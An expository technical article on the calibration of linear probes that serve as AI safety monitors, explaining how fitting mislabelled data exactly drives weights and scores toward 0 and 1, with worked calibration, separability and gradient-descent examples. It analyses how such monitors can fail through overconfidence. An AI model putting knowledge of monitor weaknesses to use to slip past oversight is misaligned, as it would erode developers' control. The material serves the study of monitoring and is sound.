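# Calibration of linear probe scores when noisy labels are fitted exactly

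## Probe scores, wrong labels and what calibration means

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Developers train probes to flag harmful requests, false answers or deception, and run them as monitors. When a prompt's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply or sends the prompt to a slower, better classifier. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed their inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for requests whose answers would help a cyber-attack, and Google used the findings in monitors it has since deployed on Gemini.

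Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9999 on each of a thousand prompts, of which 900 are labelled "harmful" and 100 "harmless". If 0.9999 were an accurate probability that a prompt is labelled "harmful", only about one prompt in ten thousand would be labelled "harmless", so we would expect none, or perhaps one, among the thousand instead of a hundred. The score is therefore not an accurate probability, though the monitor may still be very good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

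Wrong training labels can produce such a monitor. A probe often has more inputs than training examples, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. It then fits the wrong labels too, its weights keep growing as long as training runs, and its scores move towards 0 and 1.

Scores this extreme do turn up in practice. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. On a question about p-values, their probe on the model Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer a score of 1.000 for correctness, and the right answer 0.003. (Their labels came from the exam's answer key and their training penalised large weights,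 so label errors are probably not the main cause there. A probe can become overconfident without them.)

### From activation to score

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation x, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The activation's dimension d is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, two of the models that Mishra and colleagues probed. A probe for whole texts needs one vector per text. Mishra and colleagues used the activation at the last token of the question, while the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages over all tokens.

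The probe itself is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each of the d inputs, collected in a vector w, and an intercept b, and it computes the logit

z = w·x + b.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit z to the probe score s. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2.20 gives 0.9, and a logit of 9.21 gives 0.9999. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(s/(1 − s)). For example, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of nine to one, so its logit is log 9, or about 2.20.

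Training adjusts w and b to make the logistic loss small. For an example with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and score s, the loss is

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

and training minimises its average over the examples. Many papers call it binary cross-entropy. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) writes out this same recipe for a probe that detects whether an AI agent's input contains a hostile instruction planted by a third party. On a positive example the loss is 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.9999, so there is always a little left to gain by pushing a correct score further out. On a negative example, a score of 0.9999 costs 9.21.

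The weight norm ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it sets the scale of the logits. Take a probe with no intercept and three texts whose logits are −1, 0.5 and 1, and multiply w by 3 and then by 10:

| Text | Logit | Score | Score with 3w | Score with 10w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.993 |
| C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99995 |

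C stays ahead of B and B ahead of A in every column, and each text stays on its own side of 0.5. All that changes is how sure the scores look. (An intercept that stays put while w grows leaves the order alone as well, though it can let a text cross 0.5.)

### Calibration and how to measure it

Scores are calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the cases that score p are positive. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, define the calibration error at level p as p minus the share of positives among cases with that score. In their example, a classifier outputs 0.9 where 80% of cases are positive, so the error is +0.1 and the classifier is overconfident at that level. Below 0.5, overconfidence gives a negative error. A score of 0.1 where 20% of cases are positive is overconfident because 0.1 is closer to 0 than 0.2 is.

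Few test cases share the same score, so people sort scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's mean score, and if the scores are calibrated, the points follow the diagonal. *LiST* (2026), which credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler (1977), uses it on baseline image classifiers, each with a different fixed Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input). As the constant grows, the classifiers go from underconfident to calibrated to overconfident. For a linear probe's logit, this constant is the norm of the weights.

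The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram to one number, the average gap between mean score and frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. Suppose that 200 prompts fall into three of five equal bins:

| Scores | Prompts | Mean score | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 80 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

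The ECE is (100 × 0.10 + 20 × 0 + 80 × 0.13)/200, or 0.102. Mishra and colleagues, using ten bins, found ECEs between 0.19 and 0.27 for their four models on text in the style of the training data. The customary limit for a well-calibrated score is 0.05.

The bins are the weak point of this measure. Gaps of opposite sign cancel inside a bin. Suppose half the prompts in the top bin score 0.82 and are all positive, while the other half score 1.00 and are 80% positive. The bin then has a mean score of 0.91 and a frequency of 0.90, so two errors of about 0.2 produce a gap of only 0.01. Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but hold fewer cases. *NEXUS* (2026), which tests a risk scorer for AI agents, spreads 128 cases over 15 bins, fewer than nine per bin on average, and therefore treats its diagram as qualitative. With eight cases and a true frequency of 0.9, chance alone typically moves the observed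 share by about 0.1, so even a perfectly calibrated score would get an ECE well above zero. The measure is also insensitive to differences between saturated scores. Replacing 0.99 with 0.9999 changes a gap by less than 0.01, although the claimed odds rise about a hundredfold.

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). The log loss is the logistic loss computed on cases outside the training set. For the thousand prompts at the start, the Brier score is 0.100, and a constant score of 0.9 would have given a slightly lower 0.090. The log loss is 0.92, where a constant 0.9 would have given 0.33. Even a constant 0.5 would have done better, with 0.69. A single mistake adds at most 1 to the sum behind the Brier score but can add any amount to the log loss, so the log loss is the more useful measure for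 scores near 0 and 1.

### Ranking without calibration

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, so every column of scores in the first table above would give the same AUROC. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports a test of this on language models that answered yes or no to causal claims. Shrinking the logits of one model, Gemma-31B, lowered its ECE and Brier score but barely changed its AUROC.

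A probe can therefore rank examples well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes reach an AUROC near 1.0 at most layers of four reasoning models, yet their ECE is high at the lower layers. A monitor that gives every prompt the same score, the overall share of harmful prompts, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe-based monitor and a baseline that uses no activations have almost the same ECE (0.104 and 0.106), but the monitor ranks better (AUROC 0.76 against 0.70) and has a lower Brier score (0.204 against 0.229).

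Calibration also depends on which cases are pooled. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a detector of alignment failures, on many benchmarks. Jev's ECE is low (0.047) when all the benchmarks are pooled. Across individual benchmarks, however, the median gap between its mean probability and the true share of positives is 0.125. AUROC, which has a median of 0.905 across the benchmarks, doesn't measure this gap, and it is sometimes the only metric reported. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trains probes on 20 models with up to a million labels each and measures error as 1 − AUROC, so its scaling laws don't cover calibration.

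Some probes are well calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 or less on four kinds of text in a small-scale analysis. The labels there are probably very clean, because there is usually a record of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) finds an ECE of 0.044 for a probe on a forecasting model. The model's own stated probabilities had a higher ECE of 0.093. For example, 70% of the forecasts given a probability of 0.93 were correct.

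### Where wrong labels come from

The noisy label is the label as recorded, and the clean label is the true one. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) calls a mismatch between the two a flip and assumes, as is common, that each label is more likely to be right than flipped. The flip rate η is the share of labels that are flipped.

Some wrong labels come from human annotators. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses 50,000 news articles across four topics, each with three human labels. Taking the worst label for each article, a deliberate worst case, makes 37.8% of the labels wrong. Model-written labels are cheaper, but their quality varies widely. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that labels from a language-model judge were right only 74.9% of the time on its benchmark, TRIVIA+. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination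 Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) trained probes on labels from a heuristic and from the model Mistral-7B, with no human annotation, and lists label noise as a drawback of this approach.

Careful filtering can greatly reduce the rate of wrong labels. For its training data on sabotage and deception, *Telling FIBS* (2026) had a strong model, Claude Fable 5, reread random samples of the rows that survived filtering, and estimates that 0.74% of them are mislabeled (95% interval 0.57 to 0.99%). The estimate treats Fable's verdicts as correct, so it misses any errors that Fable shares with the earlier labels. Labels can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels mark some correct answers as incorrect, along with any answer the automatic grader could not parse, and the probes were trained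 on those labels.

Another kind of label error occurs when a probe scores single tokens but the labels describe whole texts. Copying the label "harmful" from an answer to each of its tokens mislabels most of them because, as *Safe responses matter* (2026) points out, a harmful output need not consist of harmful tokens. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reduces this mismatch by annotating individual names and facts in a response, and drops annotations it cannot confidently match to the text.

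Flipped labels need to be separated from truly ambiguous cases. If well-informed readers split evenly over whether a prompt is harmful, its clean probability is about 0.5, and more careful labelling won't change that. The judge in *Telling FIBS* has separate verdicts for ambiguous and unverifiable statements, which keeps them from being counted as errors. The noisy label sets in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reflect the same difference. One method flips labels at random across the whole set, while another substitutes the label of an annotator who disagreed, so the noise falls on cases that people found hard.

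Recorded labels alone are not enough to distinguish labelling errors from real uncertainty about whether a prompt is harmful. A prompt that is certainly harmful but has a 10% chance of being mislabelled is labelled "harmful" nine times in ten, and so is a prompt that is harmful with probability 0.9 and always labelled correctly. Telling these cases apart requires better labels or outside knowledge of how the labelling went wrong.

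### The right score under label noise

Suppose a case is positive with clean probability p, and every label flips with the same probability η. The recorded label is positive either because the case is positive and its label survived, or because the case is negative and its label flipped:

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives the general form, for any number of classes and for flip rates that vary from case to case. At η = 0.1, the formula is q = 0.1 + 0.8p. A clean probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892, a clean probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and q is always between 0.1 and 0.9. The share of positive labels among cases with a given score is an average of their values of q, so it stays in that range too. A logit calibrated to the noisy labels therefore stays between −log 9 and log 9, or about −2.20 and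 2.20. The monitor that outputs 0.9999 has a logit of 9.21, which is well outside this range.

The ceiling is log((1 − η)/η), and it comes down quickly as labels get worse:

| Flip rate | Highest calibrated score | Highest calibrated logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | 0.993 | 4.90 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25.1% | 0.749 | 1.09 |

The first and last rows use the error rates from *Telling FIBS* and from the TRIVIA+ judge, as if those errors fell evenly on both classes. Even the cleanest of these datasets gives no support for a score of 0.9999. (Papers differ on what a noise rate is. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a label under uniform noise gives way, with probability ε, to a randomly selected one. If that draw can return the correct label, the flip rate for two classes is only ε/2.)

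Errors rarely fall evenly. Write η₀ for the chance that a negative case gets a positive label and η₁ for the chance that a positive case gets a negative one. Then

q = η₀ + (1 − η₀ − η₁)p,

which runs from η₀ to 1 − η₁. Annotators who miss a fifth of harmful prompts but wrongly flag only 2% of harmless ones give η₀ = 0.02 and η₁ = 0.2, and a calibrated logit then lies between −3.89 and 1.39. Labels copied to tokens are a lopsided case. Take 1,000 tokens from harmful answers, of which 100 are themselves harmful, and 1,000 tokens from harmless answers. Of the 1,900 harmless tokens, 900 carry a positive label, so η₀ is 0.47 and η₁ is zero. If nothing in the activations gave away which answer a harmless token came from, the calibrated score for every one of them would be 0.47.

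If η₀ and η₁ are the same for all cases and add up to less than 1, q rises with p, so ranking by either gives the same order. Flip rates that vary between cases can change that order. For example, a prompt with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.3 has q = 0.66, while one with p = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.05 has q = 0.77, so ranking by q puts the less harmful prompt first. The heuristic labels in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* carry this risk because the heuristic fails to recognise answers that paraphrase their source, so its errors are concentrated in one kind of text.

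A score can be calibrated to the noisy label or to the clean one, but generally not to both. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that the true probabilities of the noisy label are not calibrated to the clean label. If there are two classes and labels in both are flipped with the same probability η, then among cases where a score calibrated to the noisy label equals s, the share of clean positives is (s − η)/(1 − 2η). For η above zero, this share equals s only at s = 0.5. A score calibrated to noisy labels is therefore underconfident about the clean label. At η = 0.1, for example, a score of 0.82 corresponds to a clean positive share of 0.9, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a share of 1.

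For the monitor with the hundred exceptions, the accuracy of the 0.9999 score depends on whether the "harmless" labels are correct. If all hundred are mistakes, every one of the thousand prompts is harmful, and 0.9999 is almost exactly right about the truth but badly wrong about the labels. If the hundred prompts are harmless, it is wrong about both. A test set labelled the same way gives the same ECE in either case. The post *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that its probes underestimate stakes relative to labels written by GPT-4o, which leaves open how the scores compare with the actual stakes. The difference between matching the labels and matching the truth matters to anyone who sets an alarm threshold by reading the score as a probability of harm.

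If the flip rates are known, the clean probability can be calculated as p = (q − η₀)/(1 − η₀ − η₁). *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) corrects a trained classifier's outputs in a similar way, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* does so for many classes by inverting the matrix of flip probabilities. But the correction works only if the input is close to q. If both flip rates are 0.1, an input of 0.9999 gives a clean probability of 1.12.

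## Why a probe can fit wrong labels without error

Suppose ten harmful training prompts have nearly the same activation, and one of them is mislabelled "harmless". If a probe had to give all ten the same score, the training loss would be lowest at 0.9, which is also the calibrated score. But a probe with enough input dimensions can score the nine near 1 and the mislabelled one near 0, which lowers the loss. Whether it can do this across a whole training set depends mainly on the number of examples, n, and the dimension of the activations, d.

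### More dimensions than examples

Stack the n training activations as the rows of a matrix X, and leave out the intercept for now. Xw is then the list of the n logits. Write the recorded labels as a vector u, with +1 for each positive and −1 for each negative. If the rows are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), X has rank n. Its columns then span the whole n-dimensional space, so Xw = u has a solution whatever u is. One solution is

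w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹u.

With these weights, every positive example gets a logit of 1 and every negative example a logit of −1, so the training set is linearly separable. The same argument works for any labels, so separating weights would still exist if we flipped a tenth of the labels or assigned them all at random.

For example, two prompts might have activations (2, 1) and (2, 0.9). If both have positive labels, the weights w = (0.5, 0) give each a logit of 1. If the second label is flipped, w = (−9.5, 20) gives logits of 1 and −1. The probe then fits the wrong label exactly, but its weight norm has increased from 0.5 to about 22.

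Linear independence requires n to be at most d. An intercept raises this limit to d + 1 because it acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. When the activations are independent, a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe has learned anything. If one more prompt is added and the activations are still independent, some hyperplanes that fit all the old labels classify the new prompt as harmful and others classify it as harmless.

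### Cover's count of separable labellings

Beyond n = d, some labellings become impossible to fit. The information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ones that remain in a well-known article of 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already stated the result and traced its proof back to the geometer Schläfli. The count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is then

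C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of n points and add another point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, and the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. Hence

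C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1),

and applying this repeatedly from C(1, d) = 2 gives the sum above.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that are separable. This share equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. If n is at most d, there aren't enough tosses to produce d heads, so every labelling is separable. If n = 2d, the probability that 2d − 1 tosses produce fewer than d heads is exactly half, by symmetry. For example, if the points are the four corners of a square and the probe has an intercept, then n = 4 and d is effectively 3. Three tosses give fewer than three heads with probability 7/8, which matches the 14 of 16 labellings that are separable. In the other two, opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

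For d = 4,096, the dimension in Llama-3-8B, the normal approximation in Orhan's note gives these shares:

| Training examples n | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| up to 4,096 | 100% (exact) |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,100 | 85% |
| 8,192 | 50% (exact) |
| 8,300 | 12% |
| 8,400 | 1% |
| 9,000 | about 10⁻¹⁵% |

Nearly all of the drop happens within 400 examples. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2022) describes the share as an S-shaped curve in n that sharpens into a step as the dimension grows. Cover therefore proposed 2d, or two random examples per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

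### When labels depend on the activations

Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, but a useful probe's labels are related to the activations, which makes separation easier. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates how much easier for Gaussian features.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights and intercept that minimise the logistic training loss, does not always exist. On a separable training set, scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum and the weights grow without limit. The estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning every hyperplane leaves at least one example strictly on the wrong side.

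In Candès and Sur's model, an example is positive with probability σ(β₀ + β·x), where β₀ and β are the true intercept and weights. The signal strength is the typical size of this true logit. They let n and d grow with the ratio d/n held fixed, and prove that there is a sharp boundary. If d/n is above it, the probability that the data are separable tends to 1. Below it, that probability tends to 0. For balanced classes (β₀ = 0) the boundary is

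h = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

V is an example's signed distance from the true hyperplane, in standard deviations, and is positive when the example lies on the side that matches its label. Z is an independent standard normal variable that represents the directions unrelated to the label.

When there is no signal, V is a normal variable independent of Z. Then tV − Z is symmetric around 0 with variance 1 + t², so the expectation is (1 + t²)/2. It is smallest at t = 0, where it equals 1/2. The boundary is therefore d/n = 1/2, which matches Cover's result, n = 2d.

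With a signal, V is usually positive. A negative t then makes tV − Z negative for most examples, and the expectation falls below 1/2. As the signal grows without limit, the boundary falls to 0. The true direction already puts most examples on the correct side, so the other dimensions are needed only to separate the exceptions. A concept that a model represents clearly therefore gives separable training sets at larger n than one it barely represents.

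Unequal classes have a similar effect, since the intercept alone gets the larger class right. If 90% of the labels are positive and there is no other signal, the boundary is 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations of this case with 4,000 examples, the estimate existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28.

Flipped labels work against separation. Candès and Sur prove their result for labels from a logistic model, but the formula uses the labels only through V, so it should carry over to a simple model of label noise. Suppose a hyperplane divides the clean labels perfectly into two equal classes, and each label then flips with probability η. V is now positive with probability 1 − η, and minimising over t gives:

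| Flip rate η | Boundary d/n | Separable up to about (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 1% | 0.149 | n = 27,500 |
| 5% | 0.262 | n = 15,600 |
| 10% | 0.334 | n = 12,300 |
| 25% | 0.445 | n = 9,200 |
| 50% | 0.500 | n = 8,200 |

At a flip rate of 10%, a probe on 4,096-dimensional Gaussian activations could fit 10,000 labels without error, including about 1,000 wrong ones. A hundred thousand labels with the same flip rate would be far more than it could fit. Noise makes separation rarer when n is large compared with d, but even labels that are pure noise don't raise the boundary in d/n above 1/2. When n is at most d and the activations are linearly independent, the probe can separate the labels however noisy they are.

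### What changes with real activations

Activations are not independent Gaussian features. Correlation between the dimensions matters less than one might expect. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, note that for Gaussian features the boundary doesn't depend on the details of the covariance, as long as it has full rank. An invertible linear map turns correlated features into independent ones, and it also turns any separating hyperplane into another separating hyperplane. The shape of the distribution can matter more. Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extend the boundary to elliptical distributions, a family that includes some with heavier tails than the Gaussian, but they warn that the formula can fail, for example with log-normal features. The figures in the table above are therefore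 only rough guides for a real probe. (The argument from linear independence assumes no distribution at all.)

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that if the activations lie exactly in a subspace of r dimensions, Cover's count holds with r in place of d, provided every set of r points is linearly independent. If some set of r points is dependent, the count is strictly lower. With 3,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every labelling is separable if the activations are linearly independent. If they span only 1,000 dimensions, almost no random labelling is separable.

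Activations have low *effective* rank when most of their variation lies in a few directions, with a little left in the rest. The exact rank can still be full, so the probe can still separate the data, but only with large weights. If the activations vary by about 0.001 along some direction, changing a logit by 1 along it takes a weight of about 1,000. A probe trained briefly or with a weight penalty may never use such a direction, and it then behaves as if d were smaller.

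If two near-duplicate prompts have opposite labels and their activations are a distance δ apart, giving them logits of 1 and −1 takes a weight norm of at least 2/δ. No weights can do this for exact duplicates. Even with such a contradictory pair, the weights can grow without bound if the remaining activations are independent, because the probe can put its hyperplane through the duplicated point and separate everything else. Candès and Sur call this quasi-complete separation, and the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist in that case either. If a prompt appears ten times with nine "harmful" labels, its score can settle at 0.9 while every other prompt's score approaches 0 or 1.

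Training on single tokens makes n much larger. Two thousand texts of 500 tokens each give a million examples, but these aren't independent, since tokens from the same text share a label and often have similar activations. Giving every token its text's label also produces exact contradictions. In most current language models, an activation depends only on the token itself and those before it, so a harmful and a harmless request that both begin with "How" have identical activations at that word but opposite labels. A probe that averages its logits over each text's tokens avoids this, because the average logit equals the logit of the average activation, so each text counts as a single example.

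Developers can also reduce the dimension before fitting, for instance by keeping only the 100 directions in which the activations vary most. With 3,000 examples, d/n is then 0.03, well below the boundary of 0.149 for a flip rate of 1%, so the probe could no longer fit all the wrong labels.

### Which regime probes are in

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-attack probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 multi-turn attacks. If the activations had 4,096 dimensions and were linearly independent, any labelling of them would be separable. With the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, practically every labelling is still separable by Cover's count. Kramár and colleagues also compare probes on public datasets, some of which may have as few as 128 examples, using the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-9B. The example in *From Behavior to Mechanism*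 has even fewer examples per input, with 100 examples and 8,192 inputs.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses far more data, up to a million labels per model. At d = 4,096, d/n is then about 0.004, so even a very low flip rate would rule out an exact fit. These few examples can't establish what is typical, but they suggest that curated sets of a few thousand prompts or fewer usually fall in the separable regime, while very large sets with machine-written labels do not.

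### Testing for separability

The quickest check is the rank of X with a column of ones added for the intercept. If the rank is n, the probe can fit any labelling and no further test is needed. If it is lower, a linear programme (an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear) settles the matter. Candès and Sur use this one, with uᵢ again equal to +1 or −1:

maximise the sum of uᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) over all examples,

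subject to uᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 0 for every i,

with b and every entry of w between −1 and 1.

Setting every variable to zero always satisfies the constraints and gives a sum of 0. If the best sum is above 0, the data are completely or quasi-completely separable, and the training loss has no minimum. A second test, for complete separation alone, needs no objective or bounds. The training set is completely separable exactly when some w and b satisfy uᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i. If the set contains one pair of identical inputs with opposite labels, the second test has no solution, but the first programme can still detect quasi-complete separation.

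Training the probe can also show that the set is separable, but it can't show that it isn't. If every training example ends up on the correct side of a score of 0.5, the weights define a separating hyperplane. If errors remain, the set may be inseparable, or training may have stopped too soon or penalised the weights too heavily. The perceptron rule, a training procedure mentioned in Cover's report, is certain to reach a separating hyperplane in a finite number of steps if one exists. But the number of steps can't be predicted without knowing the margin, so an unfinished run doesn't show whether the set is separable.

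Repeating the linear programme with shuffled labels is also useful. If the true labels are separable and the shuffled ones aren't, the exact fit depends on a real relation between activations and labels. If the shuffled labels are separable too, the probe has enough dimensions to fit wrong labels as easily as right ones.

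## How the weight norm grows during training

On a separable training set, the logistic loss has no minimum. To prove this, we again let uᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the recorded label and treat the intercept as one more weight. The signed logit uᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive if the probe agrees with the recorded label and negative if it disagrees. Each example's loss, log(1 + e^(−uᵢw·xᵢ)), falls as the signed logit rises.

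If weights w₀ separate the data, their signed logits are all positive. Adding w₀ to any weights w then raises every signed logit and lowers every term of the loss, so no w is a minimum. The same proof works for quasi-complete separation, where adding w₀ raises some signed logits and lowers none.

The loss is positive at every finite w but tends to zero along a separating direction (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if gradient descent takes small enough steps, then from any starting point the loss tends to zero while the weight norm and every signed logit grow without limit.

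### The one-weight case

The speed of this growth is easiest to see with one training example, one weight and no intercept. Let x = 1 with a positive label, so that the logit is simply w. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The weight then changes at the rate

dw/dt = 1 − σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^w).

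Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 gives

w + e^w − 1 = t.

For large t the exponential dominates, so w is close to log t:

| t | Weight (and logit) | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the logit and divides the loss by about ten. The growth slows because the gradient is 1 minus the score, which is almost zero, but never exactly zero, once the score is near 1.

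The weight grows without limit only because increasing it doesn't raise the loss on any training example. If one in ten examples at x = 1 were negative, the weight would stop growing at the calibrated logit, log 9 ≈ 2.20.

### The maximum-margin direction

With many weights, training also has to settle on a direction. Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent on separable data behaves as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

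Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, the shortest w for which every signed logit is at least 1. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The result doesn't depend on the starting weights, which only affect the residual. (Soudry and colleagues sum the loss over the examples. Averaging it instead slows training by a factor of n, which subtracts ŵ log n, a constant that also goes into the residual.)

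The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the one-weight case. Once an example has a large signed logit m, its contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−m). The examples with the smallest signed logits, which are the points nearest the hyperplane, therefore eventually account for almost all of the gradient. These points are called support vectors. The weights end up as a positive combination of the support vectors, each multiplied by its label, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

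A point with signed logit 1 lies at a distance 1/‖w‖ from the hyperplane. The nearest points have signed logit 1 under ŵ, so if γ is the margin,

‖ŵ‖ = 1/γ, and ‖w(t)‖ is roughly (log t)/γ.

A tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3/γ to the weight norm, where γ is the margin. The increase is about 2.3 for a margin of 1 and 230 for a margin of 0.01. In both cases, the signed logit of the training point nearest the decision boundary grows like log t. The weights grow larger when the margin is small because even a modest logit on the hardest examples then requires large weights.

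Soudry and colleagues note that treating the intercept as an extra weight includes it in the norm that ŵ minimises. The limit is then the maximum-margin separator in the extended space, which generally differs from the one a standard support vector machine finds.

For almost all datasets, the distance between the probe's direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes late training as a steady increase in the norm with a slow rotation of the direction. After a few hundred steps, a probe may still be far from ŵ, in which case the formula gives the trend but not the exact weights.

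Soudry and colleagues also measured this growth in a convolutional network trained on images, whose last layer is a linear classifier on learned features. The norm of that layer was 13.6 after 50 passes through the data, 19.6 after 200 and 27.5 after 4,000. The number of passes had grown eightyfold, but the norm had only doubled. (The features were changing too, so this is only a rough parallel to a probe.)

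### A hundred prompts, ten of them mislabelled

Label errors make the weight norm grow faster by shrinking the margin. As an example, suppose there are 100 training prompts whose activations have 101 coordinates. The first coordinate, the signal, is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. Each prompt also has a private coordinate, which is 1 for that prompt and 0 for the others. The private coordinates represent whatever is peculiar to each prompt, and they make the activations linearly independent. Ten of the labels are flipped, so η = 0.1.

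Let v be the weight on the signal, and let aᵢ be the weight on prompt i's private coordinate, multiplied by its recorded label uᵢ. The signed logit is v + aᵢ if the label is right and aᵢ − v if it is wrong. To reach a signed logit of 1 with the least weight, a correctly labelled prompt needs aᵢ = 1 − v, and a mislabelled one needs aᵢ = 1 + v. This gives

‖w‖² = v² + 90(1 − v)² + 10(1 + v)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 202v = 160, so v is about 0.79. For n prompts in general, v = n(1 − 2η)/(n + 1). The squared length of ŵ then divides up as follows:

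| Weights | Number | Size of each | Contribution to ‖ŵ‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0.792 | 0.63 (2%) |
| Private, right label | 90 | 0.208 | 3.89 (11%) |
| Private, wrong label | 10 | 1.792 | 32.12 (88%) |

The total squared length is 36.63, so ‖ŵ‖ is 6.05 and the margin is 0.165. The weights that memorise the ten wrong labels account for 88% of the squared length. Without wrong labels, v would be 0.990, ‖ŵ‖ would be 0.995 and the margin would be 1.005, so the ten wrong labels make the weight norm grow about six times as fast. A single wrong label would reduce the margin to 0.45.

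More data at the same flip rate η increases the weight norm further. In this model ‖ŵ‖² is about 4η(1 − η)n, so with 1,000 prompts and 100 flips ‖ŵ‖ rises to about 19. This holds only while every prompt has a coordinate that no other prompt uses, which is impossible for real activations once n is much larger than d.

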